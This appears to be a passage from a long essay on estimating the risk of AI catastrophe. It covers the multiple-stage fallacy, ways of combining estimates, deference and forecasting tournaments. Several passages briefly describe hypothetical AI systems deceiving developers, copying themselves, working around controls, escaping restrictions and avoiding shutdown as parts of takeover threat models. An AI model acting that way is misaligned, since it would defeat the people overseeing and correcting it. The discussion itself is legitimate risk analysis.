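So timidity makes the estimate too low, as Yudkowsky says, when all the stages are in fact very likely, but it makes the estimate too high when one of them is very unlikely. Soares and Thorstad disagree about which case we are in, so telling forecasters to be bolder would push their estimates further apart.

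### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky had also called a calculation by Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman was deciding whether to sign up for cryonics, which means having your body or brain frozen at death in the hope of being revived later. He listed what could go wrong, gave each item a probability and decided not to sign up.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he answered each charge. He had estimated each probability assuming that nothing earlier in the list had gone wrong, and had said so in a footnote. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating him would be too expensive, because a society that could scan his brain would probably have very cheap computers. He knew of other routes to revival, but he thought the most plausible of them had less than a 0.1% chance. He also wasn't a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics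 to work and had set his threshold for signing up before he built the model.

He conceded that it is hard to imagine being in a world where several surprising things have already happened, and he took this as a reason to trust such predictions less. He also conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, and he had to fix it.

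Kaufman also pointed out that two examples can't show whether the method usually helps or hurts. His counterexample was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. He said that estimating each step and multiplying works much better than guessing the final rate.

This is a fair answer to the claim that the method cannot work. It is less reassuring about AI, because a business can count how many visitors reach each page and correct its numbers the next week, while we have no past cases of civilisations building misaligned AI from which to count how many lost control of it. Kaufman's cryonics estimate is closer to Carlsmith's problem than the funnel is, but we don't know whether it was accurate.

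### Which side needs everything to go right

Carlsmith's report lists six things that must all be true for a catastrophe, which leads readers to look for the one that will fail. Soares and Lifland made the deeper objection that survival may be the outcome that needs many things to go right. Someone has to find a way to make powerful AI safe, and everyone who builds such AI has to use that method, even as more companies and countries learn how to build it.

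Lifland compared this to a strategy board game. A good player considers how to reach a win condition, a position from which she can be fairly sure of winning, as well as whether her opponent's next move will beat her. He thought Carlsmith's premises led readers to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world would ever reach a state in which nobody deployed a system capable of doing so.

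The risk depends heavily on the number of developers. If one developer has a 10% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the risk is 10%. If ten developers each have a 10% chance, and their chances are independent, the risk that at least one will release one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reader who pictures a single careful laboratory will therefore greatly underestimate the risk for the whole world.

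Wording can matter just as much for someone who avoids extreme probabilities. When asked for the probabilities of six stages on the way to catastrophe, she may give 80% to each, which implies a 26% risk. When asked about six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, she may again give 80% to each, which implies a 26% chance of survival and a 74% risk. The two estimates are inconsistent, but she might never notice if she answered only one set of questions.

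Carlsmith addressed this problem in an appendix, where he used fewer premises and reversed some of them so that readers could estimate the chance that a premise was false. The version with three premises came to 4.6%. He also doubted that many catastrophes would happen without his premises all being true. Almost any AI takeover would involve systems that seek power, do enormous damage and end up in control, which would make the later premises true. He could imagine exceptions to the premises about incentives and alignment difficulty, but he didn't think they made up more than about half of the risk.

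He was less persuaded by win conditions, because the chance of reaching a good and stable future depends on whether people misuse AI that works properly, on nuclear war and on many other things outside his report's scope. But he agreed that it matters how likely we are to reach a state where nobody deploys a dangerous system. His premise about damage already refers to "some" deployed systems rather than a particular one, so its wording covers the possibility of many developers. Lifland worries that readers forget this when they choose a number.

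Carlsmith's other answer was that if you estimate the whole question at once, you can easily overlook how many separate things have to be true. He also expected people with very different totals to disagree about the premises themselves, and Soares's numbers fit this. On the version with three premises, Soares still got 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's 4.6%, so using the same structure did very little to bring their estimates together. Kokotajlo's correction for the fallacy was small compared with that gap. A defender of Yudkowsky could say that the list of premises had already lowered Carlsmith's credences before he multiplied them.

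Good Judgment asked each of its superforecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed much from the figure they would have given to the whole argument, and in which direction. The group's median total was five times the product of its median credences. Taking medians can create a gap like that by itself, so the gap need not be evidence of the fallacy. Only a comparison within each person's answers could settle the question.

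### The opposite error

A person can also reach too high a number by adding up routes. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in five ways, at most one of which can happen, and each has a true probability of 2%. The total risk is 10%, but someone who puts each route at 6% gets 30%. People rarely write this sum down. More often they call the case for doom disjunctive, name several routes and leave the listener feeling that one must succeed.

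Ignoring a common cause also distorts disjunctive estimates. If any one of the three stages from before were enough for the outcome, treating them as independent coin tosses would give 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. With the hidden fact, the true figure is 63.5%, so the estimate is 24 percentage points too high, whereas the conjunctive estimate was 24 points too low. Similarly, if the ten developers all use similar methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the 65% is an overestimate.

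Psychologists have tested how people judge conjunctions and disjunctions without doing the arithmetic. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people pairs of bets on drawing coloured marbles. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. A second paid if they drew red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag that was 90% red. Most people preferred the second bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning and the first had a 50% chance. A third bet paid if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most people preferred the first bet to this one, although the third had a 52% chance of winning.

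The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust far enough. They therefore overestimate the chance that a whole chain of likely steps will happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. Bar-Hillel's bets differed by only two percentage points in their chance of winning, so people's preferences among them show the direction of the mistake better than its size.

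Details can also make a story more believable when they ought to make it less so. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension of relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the forecasters gave it an average of 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first.

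This is called the conjunction fallacy, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to replace the product with a direct estimate. A vivid account of an AI that deceives its developers, copies itself and builds a weapon may feel more likely than the probabilities of those steps allow. When someone's direct estimate is higher than their product, the product may be too low, as Kokotajlo suspected, or the direct estimate may be too high.

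In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied what happens when you unpack an event, which means replacing a general description with a list of particular ways for it to happen. Students asked about causes of death in the United States gave "natural causes" as a whole 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. Unpacking unnatural causes into accidents, homicides and other categories raised their total from 32% to 53%. Fewer than one American death in ten is unnatural, so unpacking made the estimates more accurate for natural causes but less accurate for unnatural ones.

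In *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock (2005) had specialists think through several detailed scenarios for the countries they studied, and even they gave the different outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The specialists Tetlock calls foxes, flexible thinkers who draw on many ideas, were usually better forecasters than those who relied on one big idea. But the foxes were more prone to this mistake, perhaps because they found it easier to take each scenario seriously.

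Unpacking can favour either side in the argument about AI. A reader's probability of catastrophe tends to rise after reading a list of ten ways AI could kill everyone, and to fall after reading a list of ten ways humanity could be saved. Carlsmith's chain names what a catastrophe requires, so it is not quite either kind of list, but a reader who goes through it looking for ways each requirement could fail is unpacking survival.

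### The argument over a 2.6% estimate

A recent dispute shows how much of a real disagreement the fallacy explains. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and gave his own estimate in five stages. Each stage is a way to avoid catastrophe, and each probability assumes that the earlier ways have failed.

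| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He called a 2.6% risk "totally fucking insane" and urged readers to work on AI safety. He replied to Yudkowsky's objection that he had conditioned on the failure of the earlier stages, and that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply. He thought Trump's early victories made later ones very likely, but that nothing similar holds for AI. Even if AI turned out to be misaligned and there were no warnings, he thought it far from guaranteed that everyone would die.

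Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered that calling an estimate "conditional on the earlier stages" doesn't mean you have conditioned on them. His best evidence is in the third row, where Bentham's Bulldog reused a reason for optimism from the second. Bentham's Bulldog said better methods would probably work because developers could shape a system's drives with reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for good behaviour. But the ordinary training in the second row already includes reinforcement learning, and the third row only matters in worlds where that training has failed.

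Harms suggested merging the two rows into one, which would need a 91% chance of success to give the same result. Many people who had been comfortable with 70% for each row might hesitate to give 91% if asked for that number directly.

The fifth row has a similar weakness. Bentham's Bulldog suggested that an AI might have to run experiments that people would notice before it could build a weapon. But by that stage he has already assumed that people failed to catch the AI or failed to stop it. Harms also named routes that the table leaves out, such as deliberate misuse, to which Bentham's Bulldog gave a separate 8%, and a gradual loss of human control through economic competition.

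Harms's argument against the 60% for a shutdown is weaker. He lists five things that have to go right: the AI must do something frightening, people must notice, they must join together to stop it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, all five happen only about a third of the time. This is also a staged estimate with a round number at every stage, and it raises the estimated risk because he has divided survival into stages. He was using his opponent's own method against him, but if that method is unreliable when it lowers the estimated risk, it is also unreliable when it raises it.

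Harms gives an example of how that happens. If surviving a century with superintelligence requires surviving each year, and you give each year a 99% chance because you know nothing special about it, you will conclude that there is a 63% chance of extinction. That result depends entirely on the 99% figure, even though the figure sounds cautious.

If Bentham's Bulldog stopped counting the same evidence twice and lowered the third row from 70% to 40%, the total would double to 5.2%. If he also accepted a one-third chance of a shutdown, it would rise to 8.7%, more than three times his original figure. That increase would matter to anyone who compares risks, but the estimate would still be far from the book's thesis.

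No correction to the last three rows could bring Bentham's Bulldog close to Yudkowsky and Soares. Even if better methods, shutdowns and human resistance were all certain to fail, his estimate would be only 27%, because he gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working. Most of the disagreement is about that 70%. Harms thinks that training on human approval teaches systems to please people, and that present systems mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. Bentham's Bulldog sees present systems as friendly and expects the same methods to keep working. Harms calls this the disagreement they are least likely to resolve, and they would still have it if they both used only one or two stages.

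### Sound and biased decompositions

Splitting an estimate into premises helps if the premises are easier to judge than the whole, as some of Carlsmith's are. For example, an economist with no opinion about extinction can use evidence about the cost of computing and the demand for AI agents to assess whether people will build such systems. Splitting the later premises further would help much less, since there is little evidence about them.

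The author should also be able to describe the world at each stage and what she would have learned by then. For the third row of the table above, she would have to imagine that developers have tried reward-based training on very capable systems and found that it doesn't make them safe. If her reasons for hope at that point would also have led her to expect the training to work, she has probably just relabelled her unconditional probability as a conditional one.

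A reader can check her estimate in several ways using only a second set of answers. She can estimate survival in stages and see whether the two totals add up to 100%. She can merge two stages, as Harms did, and ask whether she still believes the combined figure. She can change the order, because the chain rule gives the same product whichever premise comes first. For example, Carlsmith's first five premises imply a 5.4% chance that humanity loses power by this route. A reader who accepts all five credences can ask how likely that loss of power is before she thinks about incentives or alignment. If she says 15%, the gap of about ten points could come from a route outside the premises, a conditional probability that she set too low, or a story that made the loss of power seem more likely than it is.

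## How should doubt, disagreement and new evidence change the estimate?

Someone who has worked through Carlsmith's premises and reached 5% may still doubt the reasoning that took her there. The premises might leave out something important, or she might have weighed the evidence badly. Statisticians call this model uncertainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes it into account. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

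P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

An argument gives us only P(X given A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The reader has to judge how likely the argument is to be sound, and how likely X would be if it weren't.

Suppose someone is 95% sure that an argument for a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is sound, and would put the chance at 10% if it were unsound. Her estimate should be 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. That is six times the argument's figure, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

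Suppose an argument puts the probability of catastrophe at 50%, but a forecaster thinks it has a 20% chance of being sound and would estimate 2% without it. Her credence should be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2%, or 11.6%. The result always lies between the two figures, so doubt moves her towards what she would have believed without the argument. Doubting a reassuring argument is therefore a reason to worry more, although people often treat "the argument might be wrong" as a reason to worry less.

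"Sound" here means that the reasoning behind the number is reliable, not that all six premises are true. Carlsmith's 5% already includes a 60% chance that his premise about alignment difficulty is false, so a reader who halves his total because alignment may be easy counts the same doubt twice.

### Doubts about very small probabilities

Ord and colleagues were writing about particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One fear involved strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the chance of this at less than two in a billion for each year that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory ran. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

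The argument did contain a flaw. The physicists had reasoned that cosmic rays produce similar collisions all the time and haven't destroyed the Moon or the stars. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected figure was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs an estimate of P(X given not A) rather than a worst-case value.

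Physicists sometimes give far smaller probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. No single human argument is reliable enough to justify a credence that low.

Thorstad's estimate of one in five million for AI has a milder version of this problem. If a reader is 99% sure of his reasoning, and would put the risk at 1% if it failed, her credence should be about 0.01%, which is 500 times higher than his. She may still decide to ignore a probability that small, but she can't reach one in five million unless she is nearly certain that Thorstad has made no serious mistake.

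Small doubts about an argument hardly change a moderate estimate. Ord and colleagues give the example of a 10% risk that becomes 10.001%. But doubts about AI arguments are rarely small. A reader might think Carlsmith's argument for a 5% risk has an even chance of being sound. If she would otherwise estimate 1%, she should settle on about 3%. If she would otherwise estimate 10%, perhaps because she worries about dangers his premises don't cover, she should settle on about 7.5%.

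A second argument reduces the doubt if it could be right even when the first is wrong. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three such arguments. Any black holes the collider made should decay almost at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth, where they have done no harm. If that is wrong too, any black holes that could quickly swallow the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments about AI are often less independent. For instance, two arguments for catastrophe that assume AI systems will seek power will both fail if Thorstad is right about instrumental convergence.

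### Uncertainty about the inputs

A person can accept Carlsmith's framework and still be unsure what probability to give each premise. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates argued that this uncertainty makes the risk much lower than people think. He surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed somebody invents AGI and dropped the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers to his six questions gave 18.7%.

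Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. For each of the six questions, each run picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers to get the risk in one possible world. About 51% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. Bates gave 1.6% as his headline estimate.

The worlds cluster at the low end because one low pick makes the whole product low, and no high pick can make up for it. Four picks of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to only 1.3%.

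So most of the simulated worlds are low-risk. The problem is how Bates averaged them. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 30% or 0.1%. The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by two) is 15%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 1.7%.

When a single person is evenly split between a 30% risk and a 0.1% risk, their credence has to be the arithmetic mean. In 2,000 situations like this one, about 1,000 would carry the 30% risk and produce 300 catastrophes, and the other 1,000 would produce one. That makes 301 catastrophes in 2,000, or 15%. The geometric mean is incoherent because it gives a 1.7% chance of catastrophe and an 84% chance of survival, which don't add up to 100%.

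Bates avoided that incoherence by taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back into a probability. But this gives only 2.0% in the two-case example, so anyone who used it to price a ticket that pays £100 if the catastrophe happens would sell a ticket worth £15 for £2.

Ross Rheingans-Yoo raised this objection in the discussion below *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He calculated that the arithmetic mean of Bates's results was 9.65%, about six times the headline figure of 1.6%. Another commenter noticed that the results included a 7.6% chance of a world with a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the mean, more than the whole headline figure.

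A more basic reason the simulation couldn't have lowered anyone's credence is that, when the picks are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means. Spreading the inputs around the same means therefore doesn't change the expected risk. The 18.7% was higher than 9.65% because, as one commenter realised, Bates had also used geometric means of odds to average the answers to each question.

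Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when we would expect many. He explains it with an example from Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but finding none should surprise nobody. The example works because the average number of civilisations is very different from the probability that there are any. In the AI case, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, so its average is the probability we want.

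Bates replied that the spread of risks mattered more to him than the choice of average. He compared the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where some of the wiring is faulty. If one bad electrician did the wiring, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and otherwise it has a 1% chance. The owner should find out who did the wiring rather than plan for a figure in between.

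That advice works for houses because there is something definite to find out, but Bates's worlds are combinations of survey answers, and it isn't clear what we could learn that would show which one we live in. Rheingans-Yoo pointed out that we can divide up our uncertainty about the same 10% risk in different ways. We could say there is an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%, or a 90% chance that it is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 99.1%, and the number of worlds that count as low-risk depends on which division we choose.

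Mixing different people's answers also loses the correlation between each person's answers. Suppose one respondent gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Shuffling the answers between respondents gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. Carlsmith's reviewers tended to give high probabilities to both alignment difficulty and disempowerment or low probabilities to both, so shuffling probably makes even the arithmetic mean too low. Bates acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related argument about models in which several layers of protection must all fail. Because of how the layers are related, he argues, a person with no idea how likely each one is to fail should give catastrophe a higher probability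 than one might first suggest.

Bates was one of the winners of Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which sought the best challenges to the organization's views. A staff member later said the winning entries hadn't changed the judges' views very much.

### Combining several people's estimates

The arithmetic mean is the right rule for one person who is unsure which of several cases is real. It isn't necessarily the right rule for combining a group's estimates, because other people's estimates are evidence rather than cases that might be real.

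Suppose two people both start with a credence of 1 in 1,000. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and raises her credence to about 1%. Any average of their estimates is also about 1%. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who learns both should multiply the original odds by 100, which gives about 9%. If both people had found the same piece of evidence, 1% would be correct, and we can't tell from the two estimates alone which case we are in.

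Forecasters often default to the geometric mean of odds when pooling opinions. If three experts give odds of 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 to 100, or about 1%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 3.4% and depends mostly on the most worried expert's estimate. Rheingans-Yoo thought the geometric mean reasonable for pooling experts' estimates and suggested using it for each input, then taking the arithmetic mean over one's own remaining uncertainty before deciding how to act.

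The geometric mean also has a weakness, because a single answer of 0% makes the group's estimate 0%. Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99% to make his calculation work, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

### How far to defer to people who disagree

A person's independent impression is the probability she assigns based on the arguments alone. Her all-things-considered estimate also accounts for other people's views and her own fallibility. If she publishes only one number, readers may not know which it is.

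Geoffrey Hinton's best-known number is an all-things-considered estimate. TechSpot reported in 2025 that he saw a 10–20% chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans. In 2024 he had said that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He arrived at 10–20% by taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

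That is a large concession. If Hinton's own figure is 50% and the people he has in mind average 5%, a weighted average comes to 15% only if his own view gets a weight of about 22%.

Whether he should defer that much depends on what the others know. If they have seen the same evidence and are equally good judges, he has no reason to favour his own view just because it is his. If they haven't studied the arguments, he learns much less from their disagreement. Expertise isn't a perfect guide either, because people who already find AI frightening are more likely to spend years studying it. Bates suggested this was why the self-described experts' answers in his survey multiplied to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for all respondents.

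Carlsmith faced the same choice when the superforecasters reviewed his report and gave a median estimate of 1%. He moved only slightly towards them, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he wasn't sure how much to trust their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. Someone who has already lowered her estimate because she expects sceptics to disagree shouldn't lower it by the same amount again when they do.

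He accepted that he had to change his estimate at least a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his view, then lower numbers had to make him less confident. This seems reasonable. But if his second reason, that nobody has a proven record on questions about 2070, counts against deferring to the superforecasters, it should also make him less sure of himself.

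Another problem is that when everybody defers, some impressions get counted more than once. Imagine three people whose independent impressions are 60%, 10% and 5%, which average 25%. The first publishes 60%. The second averages this with her own 10% and publishes 35%. The third averages both published numbers with his own 5% and gets 33%. The first person's impression now accounts for half the weight in the third person's estimate, because it was also included in the second person's number.

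The same thing can happen with Hinton's range of 10 to 20%. He has already lowered it because many researchers are less worried than he is, so a listener who lowers it again for that reason counts those researchers twice. To combine his opinion with theirs, she needs his estimate before that adjustment, which is above 50% and which he doesn't usually give. A similar problem affects the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers, who saw his numbers before choosing their own.

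### Evidence that a person can see coming

Many people become more worried each time AI systems improve. Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that this is often a mistake, because anyone who expected the improvement should have been worried already.

Your present credence must equal the average of your possible future credences, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Carlsmith explains that you can still predict which way your credence will move, although people sometimes state the rule as if you couldn't.

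He gives an example about GPT-6, then a future AI model. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and that your probability of doom will be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your probability now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. It will probably rise by eight points, but there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, so the expected change is zero.

Katja Grace, another AI risk researcher, suggested a case where you can expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile down the river you expect to learn whether the waterfall exists, but not how big it is. Your estimate of the risk will probably rise to 10%, even though you expect to survive. Someone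 who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe may be in the same position, and can expect to grow a little more worried as it gets closer.

Your current credence limits how likely you should think it is that you will become much more worried. If your credence is 1%, you should think there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%, because a 10% chance of a 10% credence already accounts for the full 1%. In general, you should never give more than a 1/x chance to your credence growing by a factor of x. Someone who accepts Thorstad's 0.00002% should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that future evidence will take her above 0.2%.

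People who are waiting for a particular signal can violate this limit. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe less than one chance in a thousand until a leading scientific journal publishes the case for it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper in the next few years, and it would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above one in a thousand. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is at most a 1% chance that her confidence will ever fall to 99%.

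Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. His estimates of 5% overall and 65% for the first premise implied that, once the relevant AI systems existed, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. But when he imagined facing machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that.

Future fear can be a bad guide to what to believe now. A person with a phobia of flying knows he will think a crash likely once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't raise his estimate now because of that. Carlsmith accepts this, but trusts his future self more about AI because that self will have seen much more of the evidence. He would also defer to a future self who was less afraid. This is a judgement about his own biases, and a reader who knows she tends to overreact to vivid demonstrations could reasonably decide not to defer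 to her future self.

Frequent swings are also suspicious. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculated that a coherent person should give less than a 0.5% chance to her credence going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Carlsmith admits that his own worry changes from day to day, but he doesn't think people should keep an old number to look consistent. By his own rule, he should have given less than a 50% chance in 2021 to ever doubling his 5% estimate, and he doubled it soon afterwards. He says that new evidence might have justified the change, but that he may also have been wrong the first time.

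### Revising the premises in 2026

Neither that essay nor Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters gives a newer figure than the "more than 10%" of May 2022. Readers who want to update the original breakdown have to revise the premises themselves.

The progress of 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on the first premise. If that premise is certain, the total is 7.9%, as before. Carlsmith's credences already implied this figure, so a reader who accepted his other credences and always expected capable AI has no reason to go higher because of that progress alone.

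But the evidence usually bears on more than one premise. The table shows how a reader might revise their credences in four premises, one at a time. The new credences are illustrative, and each total also includes the changes in the rows above.

| What the reader concludes from the evidence | Premise | Old credence | New credence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The systems are certain to be feasible by 2070 | 1. Feasible | 65% | 100% | 7.9% |
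| Companies are eager to build and sell AI agents | 2. Incentives | 80% | 95% | 9.4% |
| AI systems work around their controls, which is twice as likely if alignment is difficult | 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57% | 13.4% |
| Developers notice and correct the failures, which is half as likely if humanity would go on to lose control | 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 25% | 8.4% |

The evidence in the last two rows could come from the same incident. An AI system's escape from its restrictions is evidence that alignment is difficult, but a developer catching it and stopping the training run is evidence that people can recover from failures. A reader who hears only about the escape will raise her estimate to 13.4%, while one who takes both into account will end up at 8.4%, close to her estimate before the incident.

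The fourth row is also the easiest to get wrong. Premise 5 concerns systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and these may be much better at hiding their behavior than the systems developers catch today. If developers are almost equally likely to catch today's failures whether or not humanity would later lose control, the reader should barely lower the 40%, and her total should stay close to 13%.

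## How far apart are the estimates, and can their accuracy be tested?

Carlsmith's report had only twelve reviewers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute organised a much larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people estimated the chances of various global disasters. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats.

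Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, and revised both in teams over four stages. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that helped others. A disaster counted as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar and the institute published the median answers on AI.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
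|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times as high, although both figures are tiny.

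The individual answers overlapped more than the medians suggest. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. At least a quarter of the experts were therefore below the superforecasters' median. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and the lowest quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. On each of four extinction questions, between five and eight superforecasters answered exactly zero, according to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*. By Bayes' rule, no evidence could change a credence that is really zero.

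The experts weren't a random sample of their professions either. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so recruiting a few different people could have noticeably changed their median.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others.

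Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect the outcome to embarrass them. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried others were.

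A simpler explanation is that not much arguing took place. *The Extinction Tournament* (Alexander, 2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey complained that the tournament spread persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked him to concentrate on at least 15, but he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, and who softened his view after McCluskey told him what to read.

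Other participants had similar complaints. In a comment below the institute's announcement, one wrote that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their original reasoning. They also said that they knew most of their teammates only by anonymous usernames.

Alexander put the chance of AI extinction at 33% before he saw the results, then lowered it to 20–25%. He says he didn't go lower mainly because the sceptical arguments described in McCluskey's account seemed poor to him. Someone who found those arguments better would have reason to defer more to the results.

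### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again over eight weeks in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

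The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

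The study defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or at least a million years with either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. If AI systems took permanent control and kept billions of people alive and prosperous, that would count as a catastrophe under Carlsmith's definition but not under the study's. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore not directly comparable with his 5%.

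The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates a lot. One of the best was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average.

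A coherent sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% can give at most a 1.2% chance to ever raising that estimate to 10%. If both sides expected the answer to some question to bring them together, their estimates would already be closer.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. A reader commenting below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out one notable omission. The concerned group's own list of arguments began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' version left it out. Soares and Lifland had made the same point about Carlsmith's premises.

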